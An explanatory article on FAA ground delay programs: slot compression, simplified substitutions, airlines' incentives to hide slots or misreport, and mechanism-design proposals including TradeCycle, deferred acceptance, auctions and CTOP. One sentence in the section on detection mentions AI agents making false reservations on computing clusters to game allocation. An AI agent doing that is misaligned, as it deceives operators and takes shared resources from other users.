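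An airline may want to keep an open slot for a while because it hasn't finished rearranging its flights. *Requirements for Simplified Subs* (Howard, 2004) describes a "hold flag" that the airline can set to exempt the slot from the next run of compression. After each run the system resets all flags to "release", so an airline that still wants to keep a slot must set its flag again. The reset addresses the concern that an airline could program its software to hold every slot and then neglect to release any.

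The 2004 revision also changed the default for a slot without instructions. Earlier versions held the slot automatically if the system learned of the cancellation from something other than the airline's own message, to give the airline time to look into it. The revision ended these automatic holds. Many of the flights belonged to operators outside CDM, and CDM members were supposed to report their own cancellations. Howard explains that an airline that fails to do so doesn't deserve special consideration. Compression still tries the airline's own flights first, so the airline doesn't forfeit the slot, but it no longer gets extra time to plan.

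### An offer with a condition

Under compression, an airline has to cancel a flight before it knows what it will get in return. The outcome depends on when the FAA next runs the algorithm and on what other airlines have done by then. That uncertainty is acceptable when a plane has a broken engine, but it makes cancelling a flight that could operate hard to justify.

SCS reverses the order. The airline sends a message offering to give up a slot if one of its flights can move into another. The message names the slot on offer, the flight that would move, and the earliest and latest times the airline will accept for it.

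In the specification's example, an invented airline has two flights bound for San Francisco. The flight from Atlanta has a slot at 20:40, and the flight from Dallas has one at 21:50. The airline would cancel the Atlanta flight if the Dallas flight could arrive earlier, but it can't arrive by 20:40. So the airline offers the 20:40 slot on condition that the Dallas flight lands between 20:50 and 21:20.

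The system then looks for a bridge, which is one or more flights of other airlines that it can move earlier to open a slot in the range. Suppose another airline has a flight with a 21:10 slot that could land at 20:40. That flight moves up by 30 minutes, and the Dallas flight takes the 21:10 slot, 40 minutes earlier than its old one. The Dallas flight's airline places its cancelled Atlanta flight in the vacated 21:50 slot, so it still owns two slots, and compression may later fill the one at 21:50.

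The flights involved save a total of 70 minutes however the system builds the bridge, because the slot on offer is 70 minutes earlier than the one the Dallas flight leaves. Under the airline's range of acceptable times, the Dallas flight saves between 30 and 60 of those minutes, and the flights in the bridge save the remaining 10 to 40. The airline set the latest acceptable time at 21:20 because it won't cancel the Atlanta flight unless the Dallas flight saves at least 30 minutes.

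A flight can be part of a bridge only if it has an assigned slot, can arrive earlier than that slot, and isn't due to leave within the next 30 minutes. The system first tries to move each bridging flight 30 minutes earlier. If that fails, it tries smaller moves down to 10 minutes, then moves of more than 30, and finally moves of less than 10. Howard gives no reason for this order, but leaving the smallest moves until last presumably spares airlines a new departure time that gains only two or three minutes. The method of choosing flights must also not systematically favour any airline.

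An airline may send the offer in one packet with other changes, such as the message that cancels the Atlanta flight. If the system finds no bridge, or an error anywhere in the packet, it rejects the whole packet, so the Atlanta flight stays on the schedule. The system must reply within 10 seconds and explain any failure. After a failed offer, the airline has lost only a dispatcher's time and can try a wider range, offer a different slot, or fly as planned.

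The airlines whose flights form the bridge do not approve the move, but are notified of the new times afterwards. They usually welcome the change because their flights arrive earlier, but it can disrupt an airline that is halfway through rearranging its own slots. Any airline can therefore switch bridging off for its flights at an airport. The system switches it back on after 30 minutes, or sooner if the FAA revises or compresses the program.

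An airline could keep its flights out of every bridge by sending a new "off" message every half hour, because each message restarts the 30-minute limit. The limit therefore helps when an airline forgets to switch bridging back on, but it doesn't prevent a deliberate refusal. But an airline has little to gain from refusing, because it would be turning down earlier slots for its own flights. The FAA can also switch bridging off permanently for a particular user, or for all military or all private flights.

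The specification came out of several years of meetings. Near the end, staff from American, Northwest, US Airways and United tried the procedure in simulations with the FAA's command center, much as airlines had tested RBS in war games.

### Periodic, conditional and automatic

For compression, an airline only has to report its cancellations. The algorithm handles all the open slots at an airport in one run, including those of airlines too busy to think about them. But it chooses the airline's first eligible flight, which may not be the one whose passengers are about to miss their connections. The airline can correct this afterwards by swapping its flights, provided the flights can reach their new slots.

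SCS requires more work from the airline than compression does and gives it more control. The airline picks the flight and the range, and gets an answer within seconds. In compression's first year and a half, by contrast, the FAA's specialists ran it only two or three times per program. SCS is especially useful to a small airline, whose consecutive slots may be too far apart for it to rearrange its flights alone (Xiong, *Revealed Preference of Airlines’ Behavior under Air Traffic Management Initiatives*, 2010).

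The claim that the offered slot is worth nothing to its owner is also less accurate for SCS. The hypothetical airline could still have flown the Atlanta passengers to San Francisco at 20:40. The slot becomes worthless to the airline only once it decides to cancel the flight, which it does because of the offer. SCS can therefore remove a flight that would otherwise have landed at an overloaded airport, while compression only fills a gap that already exists.

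When specialists ran compression by hand, the result would be out of date before anyone could use it if airlines kept swapping flights while the software was computing. The FAA's *Flight Schedule Monitor User's Guide* (2016) therefore tells specialists to suspend substitutions and SCS before they compress a program, which briefly prevents airlines from filling open slots themselves.

In March 2007 the FAA added adaptive compression, which runs in the background during a program. It looks for open slots at risk of going unused, moves other flights earlier to fill them, and moves the open slots later. It then updates the database and notifies the operators. Because it focuses on slots that are about to go unused, an airline has more time to find its own use for a slot than it would if the software filled every gap immediately. The FAA can switch adaptive compression off, and the 2016 guide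 still describes the manual version.

A flight's departure time can therefore change at any point during a program. Airline dispatchers receive these changes directly, but individual business operators don't, so NBAA advises them to keep checking their times. If a private jet's crew hasn't heard that its slot is now 20 minutes earlier, the jet will probably miss the slot, which will then go unused.

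SCS is still in use. The FAA's *Example Simplified Substitution (SS) block requests to TFMS via Request/Reply* lists it among the requests that flight operators can send to the agency's traffic management system. In April 2025, a joint team from the FAA and the airlines was working to make the substitution rules more effective, according to Shuler and Nursey's *CDM General Session* (2025). The team was concentrating on fluctuations in estimated flying times during a program, which can shift a flight's assigned departure time.

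### How much delay compression removed

Between January 20, 1998 and July 15, 1999, the FAA ran 1,385 compression cycles in 539 programs at 21 airports. According to Ball and colleagues, these cycles reduced planned delay by 12.7 percent on average and by 3,165,925 minutes in total. That is a reduction of about 98 hours per program across all its flights. Among airports with at least ten cycles, the reduction ranged from 7.5 percent at Atlanta to 18.2 percent at Boston.

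These figures overstate what the exchange between airlines achieved. Ball and colleagues estimate that airlines could have obtained roughly half the saving by swapping their own flights, as they could before CDM. Including that half is like crediting compression, in the eight-flight example, with a move that American could have made alone. The other half, about 1.58 million minutes, required slots to pass between airlines. At Ball and colleagues' conservative rate of $25 a minute, it was worth about $39.6 million.

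Jensen measured the savings from compression and from the airlines' own substitutions separately at San Francisco, Newark, LaGuardia and St. Louis over the first nine months of 1998. Compression reduced assigned delay by 5.6 percent, and substitutions reduced it by 9.3 percent. The method was rough because it credited compression with every change in arrival time during the 20 minutes after a compression run began, including moves within one airline.

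Some of the gap between Jensen's 5.6 percent and the later 12.7 percent is probably due to timing. At San Francisco, compression saved 2.1 percent of assigned delay in May 1998, 7.3 percent in July and 12.3 percent in September. Jensen suggests that the process was maturing, or that airlines had come to trust it and relied on it more. Savings from substitutions fell from 16.5 to 5.6 percent between May and July, which fits the idea that compression was replacing substitutions that airlines used to make themselves. But by September savings from substitutions had recovered to 11.7 percent while those from compression were still rising, so compression must have saved some delay that substitutions would not have.

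A reduction in planned delay may also overstate how much earlier flights land. Ball and colleagues counted minutes of assigned ground delay and did not subtract any extra delay in the air. An empty slot wastes capacity, but it can absorb a flight that arrives a few minutes late or was not in the plan. Compression leaves fewer of these gaps, so flights may spend some of the time saved at the gate circling near the airport. The FAA's guide recommends manual compression when there is little unplanned traffic and most flights keep to their assigned times, which is when the gaps matter least.

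The reported benefits of adaptive compression are harder to assess. By May 2008, the FAA credited it with saving 1.1 million minutes of delay and $27 million, as Drake reported in *FAA Software Programs Save Time Money* (2008). The savings work out to about $24.50 a minute, so the FAA probably multiplied the minutes by a standard rate, in which case the two figures would not be independent evidence of a benefit. It is also unclear how many of those minutes specialists would have saved anyway by running compression manually.

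Ball and colleagues found that the advantage of the airlines' cancellation messages over the old system kept growing after May 1998, especially on days with ground delay programs. This suggests that the reward made airlines report more, because a cancelled flight earns its owner a better slot only when a program is running. It does not prove it, because airlines may also plan more of their cancellations hours ahead on bad days, which makes them easier to report early.

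### What airlines want in return for a cancellation

SCS messages also show how airlines weigh a cancellation against a delay, something they don't normally reveal. Xiong used the messages that airlines sent in 2006. Excluding international flights, incomplete records and packets with more than five flights left 2,542 packets covering 6,956 flights, or about seven packets a day.

In a made-up example, United has three flights with slots at 9:00, 10:00 and 10:30. It sends a packet offering to cancel the first if the second can land between 9:30 and 10:00. The FAA finds a Delta flight with a 9:40 slot that can move to 9:00. United's second flight then takes the 9:40 slot and its third takes the 10:00 slot, which saves United 50 minutes across the two flights and Delta 40 minutes.

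United could have arranged the same three flights in other ways. With three slots at 9:40, 10:00 and 10:30, there are 33 arrangements, of which 6 have no cancellation, 18 have one and 9 have two. Some are impossible because a flight can't arrive early enough. Xiong assumed that the airline preferred the arrangement in the packet to the others, and used that to estimate how much weight it gave to delay, cancellation, aircraft size and fares.

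The result is a rate of exchange:

minutes an airline wants saved on its other flights = loss from cancelling a flight ÷ gain from one minute less delay

For a flight with 108 seats and an average fare of $118, the means in the data, Xiong's simpler model puts the loss from cancelling at about 3.46 units and the gain per minute of delay saved at about 0.0235, so the airline breaks even at just under 148 minutes. A fuller model, which accounts for the close resemblance between many of the possible arrangements, gives 106 minutes. In summary, Xiong writes that airlines will cancel a flight to save around 100 minutes of delay on their other flights in the program.

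The figure in the fuller model ranges from 68 to 127 minutes, depending on aircraft size and fares. It is 116 minutes for a flight with 150 seats and an average fare of $150. These figures exclude the delay that the cancelled flight itself avoids. The airline in the FAA's San Francisco example would cancel its Atlanta flight for a saving of 30 to 60 minutes, so it was either unusually willing to cancel or already had another reason to do so.

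The 100-minute figure applies only to flights that airlines had chosen to offer, presumably the ones they could most easily do without. Xiong's other model covers cancellations in 2006 ground delay programs generally, and its thresholds are much higher. If the program itself doesn't delay a typical flight, cancelling that flight would have to save 2,801 minutes on the airline's other flights before the airline was as likely to cancel it as to operate it. If cancelling would save nothing on other flights, the flight's own delay would have to reach 471 minutes, nearly eight hours, for the chances to be even.

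Xiong attributes the difference partly to inertia. Airlines operate most flights because they planned to, and a modest saving elsewhere doesn't prompt them to reconsider. The rate of exchange matters only once a dispatcher is already looking for a flight to cancel, so a better reward may free up fewer slots than a tool that identifies good trades.

Airlines more often cancel short flights with small or emptier aircraft, on routes where passengers can easily take a later flight. RBS ignores these differences, but when airlines choose which slots to give up, they tend to release those whose loss affects fewer passengers.

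## How airlines can still gain by misreporting

In the examples so far, an airline did best under the 1998 rules by reporting a cancellation at once. But two years after the rules took effect, Ball and colleagues warned that an airline could sometimes reduce its delay further by withholding news of a delay or cancellation while its competitors reported theirs on time. They compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

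Ball and colleagues thought airlines were kept honest by goodwill towards collaborative decision making (CDM), fear of reprisal, and limited supervision and enforcement by the FAA. They expected the goodwill to fade in such a competitive industry. Reprisal was a threat because airlines that compete at many airports can retaliate against each other at any of them. They doubted that all this would be enough once airlines knew the procedures well, especially as airlines own most of the data that would expose cheating.

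For the short run, they proposed closer monitoring. A flight that leaves late enough will arrive late, so the FAA could check departures against the delays that airlines had reported. Its software could also make substitutions for airlines that had opted out of some exchanges and weren't using their slots. Running compression more often would limit how long a withheld report could cause harm, and the FAA took a step towards this in 2007 with adaptive compression. For the long run, they preferred rewarding timely information to using punishments.

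### Arrival times under compression

In *Assignment of Arrival Slots*, Schummer and Vohra (2013) proved that compression is safe, in a limited sense, against false arrival times. They also showed by example that an airline can sometimes gain by hiding an open slot, whereas Ball and colleagues gave no worked example of profitable misreporting.

Their model starts after the FAA has rationed the slots and airlines have cancelled some flights. The slots are numbered in time order, and each has an owner, even if it is empty. Each remaining flight has an earliest slot it can use, which only its airline knows. Airlines report these times, and a rule turns the reports into a new schedule. An airline is better off if at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later. If one lands earlier and another lands later, the model doesn't rank the two schedules.

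By that definition, compression is incentive-compatible for arrival times. The algorithm checks which flights can use each open slot. If an airline falsely says that its flight can't use a slot, the flight may end up in a later one. If the airline falsely says that the flight can, the flight may get a slot it can't reach. A lie therefore either changes nothing or harms one of the airline's flights, and harm to one flight is enough to rule out a gain.

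This result depends heavily on the definition. A real airline might willingly delay a small aircraft to speed up a full one. Schummer and Vohra reply that an airline can already make such trade-offs by swapping its own flights. But *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2012, revised 2017) shows that the right to swap can itself let an airline gain by lying.

In one example, slot 1 is open and its owner has no flights left. Airline A has a flight in slot 2 that can't land any earlier and a more urgent one in slot 4. Airline B has a flight in slot 3. A's urgent flight and B's flight could both use slot 1. If A is honest, compression moves B's flight to slot 1 and A's urgent flight to slot 3. A then swaps its two flights, so the urgent one lands in slot 2. If A falsely claims that its flight in slot 2 can use slot 1, compression moves that flight to slot 1, B's flight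 to slot 2 and A's urgent flight to slot 3. After A swaps its two flights, the urgent one lands in slot 1. The false claim moves A's urgent flight one slot earlier and B's flight one slot later, and A's other flight lands in slot 3 either way.

The opportunity disappears if airlines put their own flights in the best order before compression runs rather than after. But airlines are allowed to swap flights at any time, so the FAA can't rely on them to do this first.

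### Trading with a chosen partner

Schummer and Vohra's main objection to compression concerns ownership. An airline that gives up an open slot gets another in return, but has no say in which airline it trades with. Suppose A owns the open slot 1, B owns the open slot 2, and three flights remain:

| Flight | Earliest slot it can use | Slot before | After compression | If A and B trade only with each other |
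|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B's | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A's | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A's flight can't use slot 1, so compression gives the slot to the next flight in line, which is C's, and A gets slot 3 in exchange. B's flight then moves into B's own slot 2. But A and B each own the slot the other most wants. If they swapped slots 1 and 2, each would land one slot earlier than under compression, and total delay would be the same. Compared with this swap, compression in effect takes one slot of improvement from each of A and B and gives both to C.

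In economists' terms, the compressed schedule is outside the core. A schedule is in the core if no group of airlines could make all its members better off by trading only the slots they already own. Schummer and Vohra propose an algorithm called TradeCycle that always produces a schedule in the core:

1. Draw an arrow from each flight to the earliest remaining slot it can use.
2. Draw an arrow from each occupied slot to the flight in it, and from each open slot to its owner's earliest remaining flight. If the owner has none left, draw the arrow to the earliest remaining flight of any airline.
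3. Find a loop of arrows. Give each flight in the loop the slot at the end of its arrow, remove those flights and slots, and start again.

In the example, the arrows run from B's flight to slot 1, to A's flight, to slot 2, and back to B's flight. B's flight therefore takes slot 1 and A's takes slot 2, while C's stays in slot 3. The idea comes from a 1974 method by Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf for exchanging houses without money. TradeCycle is also incentive-compatible for arrival times, in the same narrow sense as compression.

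How much the core matters here is debatable. A and B can't leave and run their own landing schedule, because the FAA controls the runway. Schummer and Vohra argue instead that airlines already have the right to trade through slot credit substitution (SCS), but that the procedure is too cumbersome for them to use that right fully. However, an airline that makes an SCS offer can't choose its partner either, since the FAA's system selects the flights that form the bridge. So it isn't clear that compression takes away a right that A and B had.

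### Slot destruction

An airline can also pretend that it still needs a slot by keeping a cancelled flight on the list and saying that the flight can't arrive any earlier, so compression doesn't reassign the slot. Schummer and Vohra call this slot destruction, because rivals can no longer use the slot. Officials worried about this even before compression began. In a 1996 memo at the US Department of Transportation, they asked whether the system could detect an airline that "sits on a slot that it is not planning to use", and whether to take the slot away.

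Compression rewards airlines for releasing slots, so an airline usually has no reason to hide one. In Schummer and Vohra's counterexample, airline A owns open slots 1 and 3, and airline B owns open slot 2.

| Flight | Earliest slot it can use | Slot before | After compression, if A releases slot 1 | After compression, if A hides slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B's first | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
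| A's | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B's second | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

If A releases slot 1, B's second flight takes it and A gets slot 7, which is useless to A. C then trades with B, moving its flight to slot 2 and leaving slot 4 to B. If A hides slot 1, B's second flight has to use B's own slot 2. C trades with A instead, moving its flight to slot 3 and leaving slot 4 to A. A's flight lands one slot earlier than if A had released slot 1, and the other three flights each land one slot later.

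This confirms the warning by Ball and colleagues, but the prisoner's dilemma fits only loosely. In that game a player always does better by defecting, whereas an airline gains by hiding a slot only under particular arrangements of slots and flights. In the eight-flight example from the compression section, American would have lost six minutes by hiding its open slot.

TradeCycle can still reward an airline for hiding an open slot. In a counterexample in the published paper, one of airline A's flights lands in slot 5 if A hides an open slot and in slot 6 if A releases it. Compression happens to reward A for releasing the slot in that case. Kellogg Insight's article about the research, *Which Plane Lands Last?* (2012), nevertheless reported that TradeCycle would make slot destruction unnecessary.

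An airline may be able to gain without lying, by setting the hold flag to keep an open slot out of the next run of compression and then using the slot itself.

### Why efficient rules reward lies

Schummer and Abizada asked whether a better rule could remove these opportunities. Their model adds the cost of delay by giving each flight a weight, the cost to the airline of landing it one slot later. An airline compares schedules by adding up these costs. A rule is Pareto-efficient if no other schedule would help one airline without hurting another. They also require that no airline ends up worse off than on the schedule it started with.

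Under any rule that meets both conditions, an airline can provably sometimes gain by misreporting its delay costs, and the same is true of arrival times and of cancellations. Even if the FAA could verify two of these perfectly, an airline could still gain by lying about the third.

The proof for delay costs uses five occupied slots. B has a flight in slot 1 that costs 1 per slot of delay, and another in slot 5 that costs 3 and could land in slot 4. A has flights in slots 2, 3 and 4 that cost 4, 4 and 3. The two airlines can both gain if B gives up slot 1 and gets slot 4, but there are two efficient ways to do this:

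| Trade | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| B's first flight moves back to slot 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B's first flight moves back to slot 3 | 5 | 1 |

Whichever trade the rule selects, one of the airlines has a reason to lie. If the rule selects the second trade, B can claim that its first flight costs 2 per slot. The second trade then appears to cost B 4 and gain it 3, so the rule can't impose it, and B gets the first trade instead. If the rule selects the first trade, A can claim that its flight in slot 2 costs only 1.5 per slot. The first trade then appears to leave A worse off by 1.5, so A gets the second.

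Lying about arrival times works in much the same way. An airline can make the less generous trade look like a loss by claiming that a flight can't land as early as it really can. In one case from the proof, airline A reports an earliest arrival for a flight that is one slot later than the true one, which raises A's true gain from 2.5 to 4.5.

The proof for cancellations needs three main airlines. A and B would gain from an exchange that leaves C slightly worse off, and each owns an open slot that it could use to compensate C. Efficiency requires at least one of them to do so. If A would be the one to compensate C, it can hide its open slot, and B has to compensate C instead.

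Schummer and Abizada see these results as partly justifying the FAA's practice of not asking airlines for their delay costs. The agency gives up some beneficial trades, but airlines would have distorted the information needed to find them.

### What deferred acceptance recovers

They then looked for rules that use only the cancellations and earliest arrival times the FAA already collects. They adapted deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962 for matching students with colleges. Each slot goes first to its owner, which keeps the slots its flights would use and rejects the rest. A rejected slot then goes to the next airline on that slot's priority list. An airline may reject a slot it was holding when it gets a better one. This continues until nobody rejects a slot that another airline might take. Each airline then arranges its own flights as it likes.

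Going through the slots from earliest to latest gives the same result and is easier to follow. Each slot goes to its owner if the owner has an unplaced flight that can use it. Otherwise, it goes to the first airline on the list that has such a flight.

In the earlier slot destruction example, with an alphabetical priority list, A gains nothing by hiding slot 1 because its flight lands in slot 4 either way. If A releases slot 1, B's second flight takes it, C's flight takes slot 2, nobody can use slot 3, A's flight takes slot 4 and B's first flight takes slot 5. If A hides slot 1, B's second flight takes slot 2, C's flight takes slot 3 and A's flight still takes slot 4.

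Schummer and Abizada prove that hiding an open slot never helps an airline, even if the airline later takes the slot back for its own use. They also prove that hiding a slot never makes any airline's flights land earlier, and that cancelling a flight never makes any remaining flight land later. So if an airline paid a competitor to postpone a cancellation, neither would gain.

However, deferred acceptance can reward an airline less than compression does for releasing a slot. In the eight-flight example, compression moved American's delayed flight up to 12:08. With deferred acceptance, that flight would land at 12:08 if American came first on every priority list, but at 12:12 if it came last. Schummer and Abizada suggest rotating the priorities as one option, which would even out this difference over time.

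An airline can sometimes still gain by misreporting arrival times, but only if one of its own flights ends up later, so it has to know its own delay costs to tell whether a lie is worthwhile. The rules also miss trades that depend on delay costs, such as the two in the five-slot example.

### Rankings, payments and coarse reports

Ho and Rodivilov (2017), in *Airport Slot Allocation Problems*, get around the impossibility results by assuming simpler preferences. They suppose that each airline ranks its flights by importance and would accept any delay to a lower-ranked flight to speed up a higher-ranked one. Their mechanism, Multiple Trading Cycles, would replace both ration-by-schedule (RBS) and compression. Airlines take turns, in a randomly drawn order, picking slots for their most important remaining flights. If an airline picks a slot that belongs to another, the owner picks first, and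 when such picks form a loop, the airlines in it trade slots.

With these preferences, the mechanism is Pareto-efficient, and airlines can't gain by misreporting arrival times or rankings, or by postponing a cancellation. But the preferences imply that an airline would delay ten flights by two hours to save one minute on its most important flight, which is hard to imagine. Each airline also gets one place in the draw for every flight it originally scheduled, so it can still get more places by scheduling more flights.

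Another way to discourage misreporting is to charge for landing slots. *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (Mehta and Vazirani, 2013) proposes a market in which airlines state what each possible landing time would cost them, and the FAA finds the schedule with the lowest total cost and sets prices for the slots. At the lowest prices that support this schedule, each flight pays for the cost it imposes on the others, so truthful reporting is best whatever anyone else reports. The proof uses a result about buyers who each want one item, so it treats every flight as a separate buyer. An airline with twenty flights in the program might still understate the urgency of one to reduce what its other flights pay.

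Replacing money with credits doesn't avoid the trade-off. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy*, prove that no credit scheme can always be efficient and truthful while also leaving no participant worse off and protecting the credits of airlines that don't trade. Their auction is not exactly truthful. It splits the airlines into groups, finds a price in each, and charges everyone the lowest. An airline's expected gain from misreporting is then at most the largest value at stake multiplied by the chance that its report changes the common price. Using more groups can reduce that chance but doesn't always, because an airline has more influence in a smaller group. In simulations of a severe capacity loss at San Francisco, the auction cut modelled costs by 7 to 18 percent compared with RBS and compression. The simulated airlines bid according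 to their true costs, so the simulations didn't test how the auction performs when airlines try to game it.

Sakai and Kawase (2026), in *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model*, study a simpler kind of report. Each vehicle reports only its preferred time slot for passing through a bottleneck, say 8:00 to 8:15. An operator then assigns passage times to minimize the total cost of passing early or late, and charges each vehicle a toll equal to the value of capacity at its assigned time.

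A vehicle whose preferred time is close to a slot boundary can sometimes gain by reporting the neighbouring slot, so the scheme isn't exactly incentive-compatible. But if the slots are narrow enough and demand and delay costs meet certain conditions, the gain is at most a constant times the square of the slot width. In a numerical example with 720 vehicles, the gain was less than 1 percent of a vehicle's average cost with 15-minute slots and less than 0.1 percent with 6-minute slots. The coarse reports reduced efficiency by 1.5 percent with the wider slots and 0.25 percent with the narrower ones.

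Without the toll, narrowing the slots never reduces the gain from lying to zero. Demand exceeds capacity at the busiest times, so the operator has to make some vehicles pass earlier than they want. Such a vehicle can get the time it wants by claiming to prefer a later one. With the toll, the more popular time costs more, which cancels almost all of the gain. The operator already dictates when everyone passes, so it needs the toll only to get honest reports.

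The theory assumes that no single vehicle can affect the schedule or the toll. That is reasonable for cars in a managed lane but not for an airline at its hub, where it may operate half the flights.

### Detection and repeated dealing

Most of these proofs deal with a single allocation in which nobody checks the reports or remembers who lied. In practice, as Schummer told Kellogg Insight, an airline would first have to work out that hiding a slot would help. The FAA would then notice that the supposed flight hadn't taken off, and would probably punish the airline. Vohra also doubted that airlines would have time to form separate trading groups during a program.

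A phantom flight is easy to expose because it never leaves, but it is much harder to prove that an airline delayed a cancellation on purpose. The airline can say that it was waiting for a mechanic or a replacement crew, and often that will be true. Ball and colleagues were worried about these deliberately late cancellations.

The difficulty of calculating which misreports would benefit an airline may also be a weaker protection than it seems. Airlines already get much of the data they would need through CDM. A dispatcher on a stormy afternoon has no time to search that data for useful misreports, but a program could do so. The same concern applies to AI agents making false reservations on computing clusters.

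Repeated dealings with the same competitors have a larger effect on whether an airline gains by misreporting. In Butler's example under the old rules, airline A saved 30 minutes of delay by announcing a cancellation late. If competitors noticed and responded by withholding information in ways that added five minutes to A's delay in every later program, A would lose its gain after six programs. At San Francisco in 1998, where the FAA ran a program about one day in three, that would have taken less than three weeks.

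But reprisals can also hurt airlines that had no part in the dispute, because slots may go unused when competitors withhold information. The threat works best when the airlines can tell who cheated and the punishment falls mainly on that airline. The FAA can arrange this more easily than competitors can.

Schummer and Vohra describe their counterexamples as proofs of concept and leave open how often airlines in real programs could gain by misreporting. Finding out would require records of the slots each airline held open and the flights it could have moved into them.

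## Allocating routes as well as slots

A runway is easier to ration than airspace. Each flight needs one slot and has nowhere else to land, and total delay is the same whatever order the FAA chooses. But when a line of thunderstorms forms over Ohio, a flight from Chicago to New York can wait for a slot on its usual route or fly farther to avoid the storm. The detour adds traffic to another route, which may then need rationing too. The flight may also need a landing slot at LaGuardia, and a slot in the airspace is useful only if it fits the one at the airport.

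### Airspace flow programs

Until 2006, the FAA dealt with storms between airports by running several ground delay programs at once. According to the FAA's *Airspace Flow Program* (2008), this often delayed flights whose routes avoided the storm and did not delay others that flew through it. A few busy airports bore most of the delay.

An airspace flow program rations access to a section of airspace. Traffic managers mark a flow constrained area, which is a line or polygon on the map. They list the flights due to cross it and set how many can cross each hour. The software then gives each flight a departure time, as in a ground delay program, and airlines can swap their flights under the same rules. An airline can also file a route around the area.

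No published timetable shows which flights will use a given piece of airspace, so the list comes from flight plans, early notices of intent and past routes. If an airline cancels a flight before the list exists, it loses the slot that flight would have had. The FAA therefore advised airlines to wait until a flight was on the list before cancelling it, so that they could put another flight in its slot. This was the kind of delay in reporting cancellations that RBS had stopped rewarding at airports.

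Some flights are subject to two programs, one for the airspace and one for the destination airport. The airport program takes precedence, and the flight gets no second departure time. The FAA holds that a flight with an assigned time in either kind of program should get no further delay, except from approved spacing measures.

This rule stops delays from piling up on one flight, but it makes the airspace harder to manage. Suppose an area can take ten flights every 20 minutes, and ten flights with times from an airport program reach it in the same 20 minutes. They fill it, and every other flight due in that period has to wait or fly around the area.

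### One program with several routes

The FAA designed the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP) to manage several constrained areas at once and let airlines choose between waiting and flying a longer route. The agency promised airspace users "as much say as possible in the reroute" in a presentation to industry, *CTOP* (2010). It deployed the program in 2014.

For each flight, an airline submits a list of acceptable routes, called a trajectory options set. Each route has a relative cost, measured in minutes of ground delay. The FAA's *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2014) includes a sample list of seven options for a flight from Denver to Washington Dulles, with costs from 0 for the preferred route to 120 for the last. The second route has a cost of 25, which means the airline would rather wait up to 25 minutes for the preferred route than take the second. An airline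 can also attach conditions, such as 45 minutes' notice for an unusually long detour.

The FAA takes flights in the order in which they were due to reach their first constrained area. For each route it calculates

adjusted cost = relative cost + ground delay until the earliest usable slot

and assigns the flight the route with the lowest total. If a route avoids every constrained area, its ground delay is zero.

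*Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (Estes and Ball, 2019) describes a flight with two routes. The direct one passes through a constrained area, and the other avoids it but takes 10 minutes longer. The airline estimates that a minute in the air costs as much as two on the ground, so it rates the longer route as equivalent to 20 minutes of ground delay. If the earliest slot on the direct route means waiting 15 minutes, the flight waits because that costs less than the longer route. If it means waiting 30 minutes, the flight takes the longer route and leaves on time.

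CTOP doesn't fully resolve the conflict between programs. If a flight's destination has a ground delay program, the flight keeps its departure time from that program and gets its cheapest route.

### Why an airline might hide a route

Five years after CTOP's introduction, Estes and Ball wrote that it had seen limited use and had not lived up to its potential. They suggest that its complexity created too much work for the FAA and airlines, and that its benefits were unclear. Mohanavelu Umamagesh's *Mechanisms for Trajectory Options Allocation in Collaborative Air Traffic Flow Management* (2018) attributes the limited use to concerns about how CTOP allocates slots and treats airlines' flights.

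One flaw in the allocation is that an airline can gain by not disclosing a route. Suppose flights reach a constrained area once a minute from 13:30, but the area can take only one every two minutes. An airline has two flights due there, one at 14:00 that would get the 14:30 slot and one at 14:10 that would get the 14:50 slot. The first flight could avoid the area at a cost of 20 minutes, and no other flight has an alternative.

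If the airline discloses the longer route, CTOP assigns it to the first flight, because 20 minutes is less than 30. Every flight behind it moves up one slot, so the second flight enters the area at 14:48, after a 38-minute delay. The airline's two flights lose a total of 58 minutes.

If the airline does not disclose the longer route, its first flight gets the 14:30 slot. The airline gives this slot to its second flight, which then waits only 20 minutes, and sends the first flight on the longer route. The airline loses 40 minutes in total, 18 fewer than if it had disclosed the route. It saves those 18 minutes at the expense of the nine flights between its two, each of which enters the area two minutes later than it would have with disclosure.

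The FAA nevertheless assured operators in its 2014 circular that there was "never a disadvantage" to submitting a set of options. That is true for the first flight by itself, which takes the longer route either way. But an airline with other flights in the program can lose, because CTOP, unlike compression, gives it nothing in return for a rerouted flight's slot. Estes and Ball point out that airlines often have later flights that could use an earlier one's slot.

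### A queue that nobody needs

CTOP can also cause excessive delay when airlines disclose every route. In a simple model by Estes and Ball, flights approach a constrained area at a rate of R a minute, and the area can take only a fraction a of them. If no flight reroutes, the kth flight waits

(1 − a)k / (aR) minutes.

If R is one flight every two minutes and a is two-thirds, the kth flight waits k minutes. Suppose any flight can avoid the area by taking a route that is 20 minutes longer. The first 19 flights wait, because their delays are shorter than 20 minutes. After that, the wait stays at 20 minutes. A third of the flights go around and the rest wait, and each of them loses 20 minutes.

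Over four hours, the 120 flights lose about 2,200 minutes in total, compared with 7,200 if none could reroute. But if the FAA sent every third flight around from the start, no queue would form. Forty flights would lose 20 minutes each, or 800 minutes in total, and the other 80 would lose nothing.

CTOP misses this saving because it compares routes only by their effect on the flight itself. A flight that waits five minutes instead of going around saves 15 minutes, but it also lengthens the wait for the flights behind it. The FAA has the information to count this added delay, but its rule leaves it out. The saving would be smaller in practice, because flights have different alternatives and the FAA would have to know in advance that capacity would stay low for a long time.

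### Repairs and their simulated results

Estes and Ball propose treating a rerouted flight like a cancelled one and applying compression to its slot. In the two-flight example, compression would first offer the 14:30 slot to the airline's second flight, so the airline would lose nothing by disclosing the longer route.

To shorten the queue, they would have the FAA add up an airline's costs across all its flights, with and without the reroute, and choose the option with the lower total. One version assumes the airline's later flights all keep their main routes. This overstates the benefit of a reroute, because some of those flights will be rerouted too. Another version calculates the airline's best combination of routes and slots in each case. Both versions count the delay a flight causes to the airline's other flights, but not to competitors' flights.

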